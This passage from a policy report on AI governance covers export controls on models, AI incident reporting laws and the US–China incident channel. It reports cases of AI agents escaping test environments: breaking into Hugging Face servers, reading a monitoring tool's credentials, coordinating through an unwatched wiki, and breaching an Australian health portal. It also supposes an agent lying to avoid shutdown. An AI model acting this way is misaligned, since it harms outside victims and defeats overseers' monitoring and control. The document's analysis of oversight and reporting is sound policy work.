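The Australia Group is a more plausible place for a narrow control. Its members, 42 countries and the EU, coordinate their export controls on items useful for making chemical and biological weapons. Neither Russia nor China belongs to it. Its lists cover pathogens, chemicals, laboratory equipment and some related software. In 2021 the group added software for DNA synthesisers that can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. An AI design tool made for such a machine might fall under that entry. A general-purpose chatbot that could explain how to grow a dangerous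 virus probably would not, because the entry covers only software for particular equipment. The group's lists also exempt information in the public domain, which would make it hard to apply them to open-weight models.

### Open-weight models and the time a control can buy

Any control on closed models loses most of its effect once an open-weight model can do the same things. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a longer gap for hacking, the ability that concerned officials in June.

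Chinese open-weight models have also spread widely, including in the United States. According to The Record, a November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the companies using such models. American companies choose them because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough. The chairs called the trend a security risk and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

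On these estimates, a perfectly enforced control on an American model would delay foreign users' access to that level of ability by three to seven months. After that, they could download a similar model from a Chinese developer, which needs no American licence to publish it. Even the 2025 rule, which covered foreign weights trained on American chips, would have exempted those downloads.

A lead of a few months over open models still matters. At METR's estimated doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of the tasks that models can complete roughly triples in six months. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, software companies could use the lead to repair many of them before criminals had a similar tool. The estimates of this lead compare open models only with closed models that the public can use. Companies' unreleased models are further ahead, so stealing their weights could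 give a thief a longer lead.

### Would controls on models make AI safer?

The argument for protecting weights is the stronger one. Theft is irreversible, and a thief can run the model unmonitored and easily remove its safeguards. The 2025 rule's security conditions for storing weights abroad addressed this risk directly and would have cost developers much less than a ban on exports. But the rule's compute threshold is now too high. According to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less compute than that to train, so the rule would not have covered them.

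Restrictions on remote use are harder to justify, because the developer can already see what users do and cut them off. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. A foreign user who switches to a downloaded model escapes this monitoring. Cutting off foreign customers can also push them towards Chinese models, which would defeat the American aim of keeping the world on American technology. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution similarly wrote in the title of a July commentary that the embargo on Anthropic "scorches" the administration's hopes of exporting American AI.

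Anthropic objected mainly to the standard the government seemed to apply. It said that no developer can yet make a model that nobody can jailbreak, so recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. Reddie agrees that perfect safeguards are unattainable and favours several layers of protection, including monitoring and checks on users. The impossibility of perfect safeguards is a good argument against recalling a model for any flaw, but a weaker one against recalling it for a jailbreak that reliably unlocks serious attacks. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent law.

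The June process did not meet that description. Commerce acted through an unpublished letter to one company, Anthropic, without stating what had made the model too dangerous or what would make it safe enough. The defence department had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, so some observers suspected that the government was singling the company out. Published criteria would have made that suspicion easier to test. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could list the technical parameters that concern it in a temporary control category, so that every developer would at least know where the limit was.

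Even a well-written export control would leave much of the danger unaddressed. It could block a hospital in Canada from using a model that a criminal in Ohio can still use, and it would not stop the developer's American staff from using the model internally.

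## Defining and reporting AI incidents

Incident reporting covers cases where a model has caused harm or nearly done so. The EU, California and China already require some reports, and New York and Illinois will from the start of 2027. Most of these duties apply only when the harm is serious, and none requires a developer to warn a foreign government whose systems its model has entered. Two incidents in mid-2026 exposed both limits. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

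### How the OECD defines an incident

The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) provides the most widely used definitions. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. For example, if a hospital's AI system recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug, the error is an incident if the patient falls ill, but a hazard if a pharmacist notices it first.

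Hazards can be as informative as incidents, because the same fault in a program can lead to either. Whether it causes harm depends only on luck or on whether someone, such as a pharmacist, catches the error. Most reporting laws nevertheless cover only incidents, and usually only serious ones.

The OECD has also designed a standard form for describing AI incidents, set out in *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*. OECD staff began with 88 possible criteria and cut them to 29 after consulting policymakers and AI experts. Seven are mandatory, including a description of what happened. The framework leaves each country free to decide how to respond to the reports it receives.

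The form would be most useful for incidents that cross borders. If officials in Canberra and Brussels recorded the same facts in the same fields, they could notice sooner that two break-ins involved the same model. But the framework does not require any government to adopt the form or any company to fill it in.

The European Commission sought to align its draft guidance on Article 73 of the EU's AI Act with the OECD's framework. Article 73 covers incidents involving high-risk systems, such as hiring software. The EU has postponed the main duties for these systems until at least December 2027. The law firm Freshfields notes that the guidance does not cover the separate duty on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report incidents.

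### What a count of news stories can show

The OECD builds its AI Incidents Monitor from news reports. Software groups the reports into events, and an AI model summarizes each event and labels it an incident or a hazard. The OECD warns readers not to present the entries as its official views.

The monitor's entry on the Hugging Face break-in shows why that warning is needed. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classes the event as an incident because it disrupted critical infrastructure. A power company's computers would clearly count, but a website where programmers share models is much more doubtful. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, lists disruption of critical infrastructure among the harms the break-in did not cause. A regulator who relied on the monitor's label could therefore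 be wrong about whether the law required a report.

Totals from the monitor are even easier to misread, because they count only the events that journalists covered and the software detected. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) used its data to report that AI risk incidents had grown exponentially, from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. But news coverage also grew in that period. ChatGPT appeared midway through it, and newspapers that had rarely written about AI began to cover it every day.

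The count also isn't adjusted for how much AI is used. If the use of AI grew fiftyfold while reported incidents grew twentyfold, the risk per use would have fallen.

The monitor also misses incidents that companies don't disclose. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over safety failures in its tests of agents, alleging that the company lost control of agents more than 80 times but publicly disclosed only 27 incidents (Radar Digital, *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests*, 2026). If the allegation is correct, a monitor that relies on the press could not have counted most of these incidents.

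Officials can use a collection of news stories about AI incidents to spot a new kind of fraud or a faulty product, and researchers can use it to find cases worth investigating, but neither can use it to determine whether AI is becoming safer.

### What developers tell each other

Developers have a private arrangement for sharing some of the information that does not reach the press. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in frontier models, threats such as attempts to misuse them, and capabilities that cause concern. A company that discovers a new way around its safeguards can use the agreement to warn its rivals before attackers try the same method on their models.

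The agreement is a voluntary one between the companies, so it does not replace notifying a government or a victim. Neither Hugging Face nor any Chinese developer was a member, although attackers can use the same methods against Chinese models.

AI developers differed in what they told the public about their agents' break-ins in 2026. OpenAI published a technical report on Hugging Face and let outside evaluators investigate. Anthropic published a detailed report after one of its models gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. Google's Gemini also hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. According to Fischer and Presta, Google did not tell the public for nearly two months, until *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

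### Which laws require a report

As of July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Three American states have since passed their own laws.

| Rule | In force | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
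| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Duty since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | A "serious incident" involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice adds fixed deadlines | EU AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an authority such as the police | $1 million per violation |
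| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| China's cybersecurity incident measures | November 2025 | A network incident that officials would rate "relatively major" or worse | 4 hours for most operators; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Cyberspace regulators; for critical infrastructure, the sector's regulator and the police | Set by other laws, mainly the Cybersecurity Law |

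Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, including models trained with more than 10^25 operations. They must track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents" and possible corrective measures, according to the text in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Act requires reports "without undue delay" but sets no fixed deadline, so the EU's voluntary code of practice does. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* lists five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The code also sets two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death.

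By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the whole code. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had refused to sign. A company that has not signed still has to report under the Act, but it can argue about how many days count as undue delay.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, ask a developer to withdraw a model from the market, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Developers can also be fined for supplying incomplete information. The Commission's reporting template states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and officials who receive one must protect trade secrets.

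**American states.** California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

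The Californian law is also limited to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a serious incident involving a capable model trained with less compute might not require a report.

Fischer and Presta report that the New York law and Illinois's SB 315 shorten the deadline to 72 hours but keep essentially the same definition. The shorter deadline does not apply to events outside that definition.

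No federal law clearly requires developers to report that an agent has escaped a test. The federal law against hacking is little help either, because prosecutors must prove that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and there may be nobody to charge if an agent acted by itself.

The Trump administration prefers a single national policy, and in December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with it. But an executive order cannot overturn a state law. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. At the end of November 2026, Fischer and Presta still described state rules as the main source of American reporting duties.

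China's measures have by far the shortest deadlines, but they regulate computer networks, not AI. An incident's rating depends on its effects, such as how many people's data leaked or how much money the victim lost. A chatbot provider would have to report a large data leak within hours, but a laboratory whose model deceived its testers would not have to report the deception unless it also caused a network incident. Separate rules on generative AI require providers to report illegal content they discover, which is a different concern from loss of control.

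None of the four sets of rules requires incidents to be reported to foreign governments. The EU's reports go to European authorities, and the Chinese measures name only Chinese authorities. California may pass its reports to the federal government but has no duty to send them abroad. A government elsewhere would usually have to learn from the company, the press or a friendly regulator that a model had reached its systems.

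### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had warnings well before the Hugging Face breach. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that an internal team noticed in late May 2026 that models in testing were reaching the open internet from an environment meant to contain them. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. In the OECD's terms, both events were probably hazards, because nobody outside OpenAI is known to have been harmed by them at that stage. No law clearly required OpenAI to report either one.

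In July, during an evaluation of hacking ability, the agents broke into Hugging Face to find the solutions. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Much of this took 13 hours. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the tool that had raised the June alert.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it before it knew whose agents were responsible. About a week later, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the agents were its own. It named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. On 28 July it added that the agents had used four accounts on other services. The full technical report followed on 26 August, about three months after the first warning.

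| Rule | Did it require a report? | To whom, and by when |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably, but lawyers disagree | The AI Office, without undue delay; within five days under the code |
| California's SB 53 | Not clearly | The Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, because it was not in force | Not applicable |
| China's measures | Almost certainly not, because they cover networks in China | Not applicable |
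| US federal law | No clear duty | Not applicable |

The European answer depends partly on the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta think the break-in arguably caused none of these. The Commission's non-binding guidelines do include cybersecurity breaches.

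Whether Article 55 applies also depends on which model was responsible, because its duties begin when a developer places a model on the market. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model for internal use only. OpenAI would have a strong defence if that model had acted alone, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-5.6 to selected customers in June.

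*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers also believe the Act does not cover incidents like this one, because it exempts research and testing on models that have not reached the market. However, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI had planned a closed test, but its agents ended up on another company's working servers, so the wording could support either reading.

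Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. That seems right, because a company whose unreleased model broke into a European hospital without help from any released model would have a better argument for not reporting it, even though the harm could be much worse.

In California, the best argument for a report would be that the agents deceived OpenAI. They coordinated through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised and read the credentials of a monitoring tool, and the evaluation was meant to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But the state would still have to show that the agents had used deceptive techniques against OpenAI and that their behaviour materially increased a catastrophic risk. Fischer and Presta judge that no breakout so far has clearly met the state's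 definition.

OpenAI did tell the European AI Office about the break-in. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that the office decided the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about their incidents were insufficient and asked both companies for more. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the inquiry as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The EU is still far from having a working reporting system if the Commission has to ask companies for the number of incidents.

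American states acted through their general legal powers. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. California sued in November. These steps may deter carelessness, but they also give other developers a reason to disclose less, because OpenAI published much more about the hack than the law clearly required and its account became useful evidence for investigators.

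### The Australian Medicare portal

The Australian case is a clearer test of international reporting than the break-in at Hugging Face because the victim was a foreign government. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached Medicare's statistics portal. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month after it discovered the breach before telling the Australian government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation.

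None of the rules in the table would have required OpenAI to send even that email. If the breach counted as a serious incident under the AI Act, OpenAI might have had to report it to the AI Office in Brussels within five days, but not to the Australian government. It is unclear whether California's law would have applied, and reports under it go to a state emergency office anyway. Australia is a close ally of the United States and belongs to the Network of testing institutes, but the Network works on how to test models and imposes no duty to report incidents.

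Data breach laws would not necessarily fill the gap. They usually require the organisation that held the data to report a breach, but that organisation may not know that anyone got in. The developer often has the best evidence, because its logs record what the agent did. Many of these laws also apply only when personal data is at risk, and most of the agents' reported attacks did not expose any.

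Many companies would give OpenAI's explanation for the delay. An early report may be wrong, and a company will not want to tell a government that it has been hacked and then withdraw the claim. But the owner of a breached system needs to change passwords and check for damage immediately, before anyone knows the full story. Reporting rules can allow for this with a short first notice and a complete account later. The EU's code of practice already provides for an initial report, regular updates and a final report.

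### Incidents that the developer misses or leaves out

A duty to report has no effect until someone notices the incident. For two months in the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents used a dormant German-language wiki to pass messages to one another, producing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity, which neither OpenAI nor the AI Office had detected, according to The Next Web.

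OpenAI confirmed the case on 5 September and later filed a report with the Commission, which would not say when it received the report. The date matters because the Act's standard for reporting is "without undue delay", and Reuters found that the company's leaders had known about the case for weeks before they said anything publicly. It is also unclear whether the law required a report at all, because nobody has shown that the agents caused measurable harm. The behaviour was alarming because the agents had set up a channel that nobody was watching, and the rules set no deadline for reporting that.

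OpenAI filed no formal report on another security problem, known as the RubyGems incident, though the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI therefore reported one incident but not the other during a period when it was under close scrutiny. Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

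Clearer wording might not be enough. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs to go to a higher authority and tried them on ten incidents involving hacking, dangerous weapons, psychological harm and groups of interacting AI systems. They found that some common ways of designing such criteria cause officials to miss incidents systematically, and that the criteria work only if other parts of the system, beginning with the definitions, are sound.

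Regulators could rely less on the developer. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaints tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. An engineer who had seen the May warnings at OpenAI could now use the whistleblower tool. Someone would then have to investigate, and Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began.

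### Lessons from aviation, nuclear power and public health

Other industries have worked on these problems for decades. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. It examines choices such as whether a regulator should run the system, whether to collect reports of near misses, and how to combine compulsory reports of serious events with voluntary reports of other events.

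American aviation has an unusually successful voluntary reporting system. Since 1976, pilots and controllers have reported mistakes and near misses to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty. A similar system for AI could have collected OpenAI's May and June warnings, which fell below every legal threshold.

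Anonymity would be much harder to protect in AI than in aviation. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers, and a report of a thousand agents escaping a test would probably identify the company immediately. Waiving penalties would also be harder to justify. A pilot who makes an honest mistake shares the danger with the passengers, whereas a company that tests carelessly mostly endangers other people and may get months ahead of its rivals.

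The clearest duty to warn foreign governments applies to nuclear accidents. After the Soviet Union was slow to admit the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September. If radioactive material from an accident could cross a border and matter for safety there, a country must notify the states that may be affected, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar rule for AI would have required someone to tell Australia about the Medicare breach at once.

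Radiation is easier to trace than an AI agent. Monitors in Sweden detected the fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet government announced the accident, so a government that hides a large release can expect its neighbours to find out. When Hugging Face detected an intrusion, it did not at first know that OpenAI's models were behind it. A state that suspected a foreign laboratory of causing an incident would need that laboratory's logs to prove it.

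The health system is designed for events that are uncertain at first. Under the International Health Regulations, a government has 48 hours to assess a possible international emergency and 24 hours after that to notify the World Health Organization (WHO). The WHO can also use unofficial reports and ask the government to confirm them. A similar power would be valuable for AI, where outside researchers found the German wiki before any regulator did. No international body currently has the authority to ask a government to confirm reports about a developer's agents.

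Even with these rules, governments sometimes delay health reports because they fear losing trade and tourism. AI developers and their governments similarly fear that an incident report might drive away customers, prompt lawsuits or reveal secrets. A developer that shared the model behind an incident would also be handing over its main product, whereas a health ministry that sends a virus sample to another country's laboratory gives away nothing it sells.

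### Talks on sharing incidents between governments

The G7 is the most active forum for an agreement on sharing information about AI incidents. Its leaders discussed the idea at Évian in June 2026, and G7 talks were still under way in the autumn, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has also raised the subject in the G20 and the UN. She argues that incidents like the one at Hugging Face often cross borders and are likely to happen again.

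A G7 arrangement would cover most of the American companies' largest foreign markets. It would not include China, which has its own AI dialogue with the United States, or Australia, the country that most clearly needed a warning in 2026. The members could make up for Australia's absence by promising to notify any affected government, as the parties to the nuclear convention do. They would also need to agree on which incidents count, which lawyers disputed in the Hugging Face case even when working from the same text.

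Some governments want a permanent organisation. Finland and Norway led a call for an international body to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries signed the call, and the EU has backed it. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI. Neither body existed by late November. The EU was then renewing its push for a global agreement, hoping that the American midterm elections had weakened President Trump's opposition.

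In the meantime, governments could make a much smaller agreement, under which each publishes an address that someone monitors at all hours and requires its developers to use it as soon as they have good evidence that a model has entered a foreign system. This would not settle what a serious incident is or who should pay for the damage, but it would have spared Australia a month's wait for an email to a public inbox. Companies would not have to reveal how their models work.

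## The US–China AI dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for incidents. The agreement is a political commitment, and each government has published only a few sentences about it. By early December, neither had said publicly what counts as an incident, who would answer an alert or whether the channel was working.

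### From Geneva to Beijing

The US and Chinese governments agreed to formal AI talks in November 2023 and held the first round in Geneva six months later. A study from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, describes the results as modest (*Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025)).

The dialogue struggled partly because of who attended. Officials from the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials.

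The two sides also wanted different things. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares China's approach to its earlier climate talks with the United States, which served partly to steady the relationship. The Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing security risks. China's science and industry ministries took part only in a supporting role, so American questions about how Chinese laboratories test their models may not have received detailed answers.

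Later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the Geneva channel did not continue under President Trump. Asia Society attributes this mainly to how the channel was staffed. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes someone who had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks but found it was not "particularly interested".

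In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed American and Chinese officials, and before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May they quietly explored reviving talks on an emergency channel. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The announcement gave no date or agenda.

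### The New York talks

The New York talks were the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. They were due to cover the risks of frontier models and tensions from the two countries' competition, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang on 20 September at JPMorgan's Manhattan headquarters. Both governments sent senior economic officials this time, which removed the mismatch between the delegations in Geneva, but none of the four runs an agency that tests AI models.

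Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. He described this as a means of communication and nothing like a treaty (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The Americans had also planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Greer said that chip export controls were not up for discussion, although China has consistently wanted to reopen the issue.

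China did not publicly respond to the alert proposal. Li called the talks "not bad", and the official account in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described them as "candid, in-depth and constructive".

### Two accounts of one agreement

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The American wording below comes from the White House fact sheet, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese wording is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

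| Point | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |

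The two texts are nearly identical apart from the name, so officials probably negotiated the wording together. "Super intelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, but the Trump administration uses it in place of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese list uses only "AI", although the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

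The difference in wording matters little while the two governments are only exchanging views, but it could matter more for the incident channel. If a simple scheduling program shut down a hospital network in both countries, China's wording would cover it, but an American official who took "super intelligence" literally could argue that the program was too ordinary to report.

Neither list mentions a signed agreement on AI. The dialogue and channel are item seven of eight on the Chinese list. That list separately mentions that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", so the governments do not appear to have planned the AI channel as part of their military links.

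By 28 September, the White House was stressing the limits of the deal. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. China was warmer, calling the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported no major breakthroughs from the summit. It also quoted Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level contacts as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

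### Bessent's November agenda

Bessent described a more ambitious dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they were setting up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents.

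EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not include testing before release or human authority over important decisions. The speech is therefore evidence of what the United States wanted to discuss, but China had not publicly agreed to that agenda.

Even if China accepted all of it, no developer would have to change anything. Officials could compare their methods for testing a model's hacking skills without requiring any company to use them. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. Exchanging methods could still be useful, because China's security assessments of public chatbots concentrate on content, while American government testers have more experience with dangerous capabilities in unreleased models.

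### Did the November round take place?

A limited news search on 6 December 2026 found no record of a separate AI round in November. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a date for one. Officials may have met privately, but the two governments publicised a similar meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry announced that the new Board of Trade had held its first session by video on 13 November.

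Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). That account does not mention the dialogue's next round or the incident channel. The next day, Bessent said the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

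Both governments could count the Shenzhen conversation as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. But an hour that also has to cover trade, Taiwan and Iran leaves no time to compare test methods. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What a working channel needs

Suppose an American company's AI agents escape a test and break into the software that runs the cranes at a container port near Shanghai. The port's operators see an intrusion from American servers. The channel would have to get an explanation to the right officials in Beijing before they decided it was an attack.

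| Requirement | What the governments had made public by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A definition of a reportable incident | No agreed definition; Bessent spoke of "serious" incidents |
| Named contacts | None |
| A time limit | None, though Bessent expected swift notice |
| A way to authenticate messages | None |
| An agreed response | None |

The port would probably count as an incident under any definition, because it is critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face break-in is harder to classify because no Chinese organisation was among the known victims, but Chinese officials would have good reason to want to know that a rival's agents could do this. A low threshold would give both sides more warning, but it would also require each to reveal more about its unreleased models, so they would probably prefer a high one.

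The channel needs an official with authority on duty at all hours in both countries. The agency that takes the call must also be able to reach the company and the victim quickly. Treasury Secretary Bessent negotiated the channel, but his department would need help from cybersecurity officials to interpret an AI agent's logs.

Chinese rules give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a major network incident, so Beijing could know about the intrusion long before Washington knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI waited a month before it told Australia about the Medicare breach. A deadline for governments would help little if it started only when the company chose to tell them.

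A criminal, or an agent trying to avoid being shut down, could falsely tell the port that the problem was over. Encryption and agreed codes can prove that a message came from the American government, but a government that had ordered the attack could still use the same channel to call it an accident. Chinese officials would probably want the agents' logs before believing this explanation, and the logs might reveal how the model works.

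The American side could promise to stop the agents, identify the servers they used and preserve the evidence. The Chinese side could promise to confirm receipt of the warning and wait a few hours before retaliating, unless the damage continued. Without such an understanding, a warning could look like an admission of guilt. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the countries lack both shared criteria for giving notice and a common view of how to respond, so either could misread a technical failure as an attack.

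The governments may have settled some of these points in private. They have good reason to keep telephone numbers and authentication codes secret, but AI developers would have to know the definition of an incident to recognise one and report it to their own government.

### Cold War precedents

The channel resembles the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments created after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. During the crisis, some messages between the leaders took hours to send, decode and translate. The memorandum that set up the hotline in June 1963 specified a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, a backup radio link through Tangier, and the equipment at each end. The leaders communicated in writing, which reduced the risk that an interpreter's mistake would make a crisis worse.

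The hotline memorandum did not define an emergency. The leaders could decide when to use the link, and they would almost certainly know about a war or a missile launch. An AI incident might begin as an odd entry in a company's logs, so lower-level staff need clearer instructions about when to report one.

A 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war is a closer model for AI alerts. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. The country whose weapon was involved also had to try to make it harmless. Unlike the 2026 announcements, the agreement specified which incidents officials had to report and how they had to respond.

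The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with accidents between the American and Soviet navies, whose ships had been following each other closely. Some had collided. The agreement required captains to keep clear of one another and to signal before certain manoeuvres, and it banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships. Naval officers met every year to review complaints. The agreement did not limit how many ships either country could build, which made it much easier to negotiate.

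An AI agreement could copy that approach by setting rules for dangerous behaviour without limiting the models themselves. For example, each government could require its developers to keep tests of hacking agents away from the open internet, and specialists from both governments could review failures once a year. Incidents would be harder to trace and control than at sea, where a captain can see the other ship and its flag and commands his own. A company may not know where its agents have gone, and their victim may not know whose they are. Governments would also have to bind private companies, whereas the two navies could give orders.

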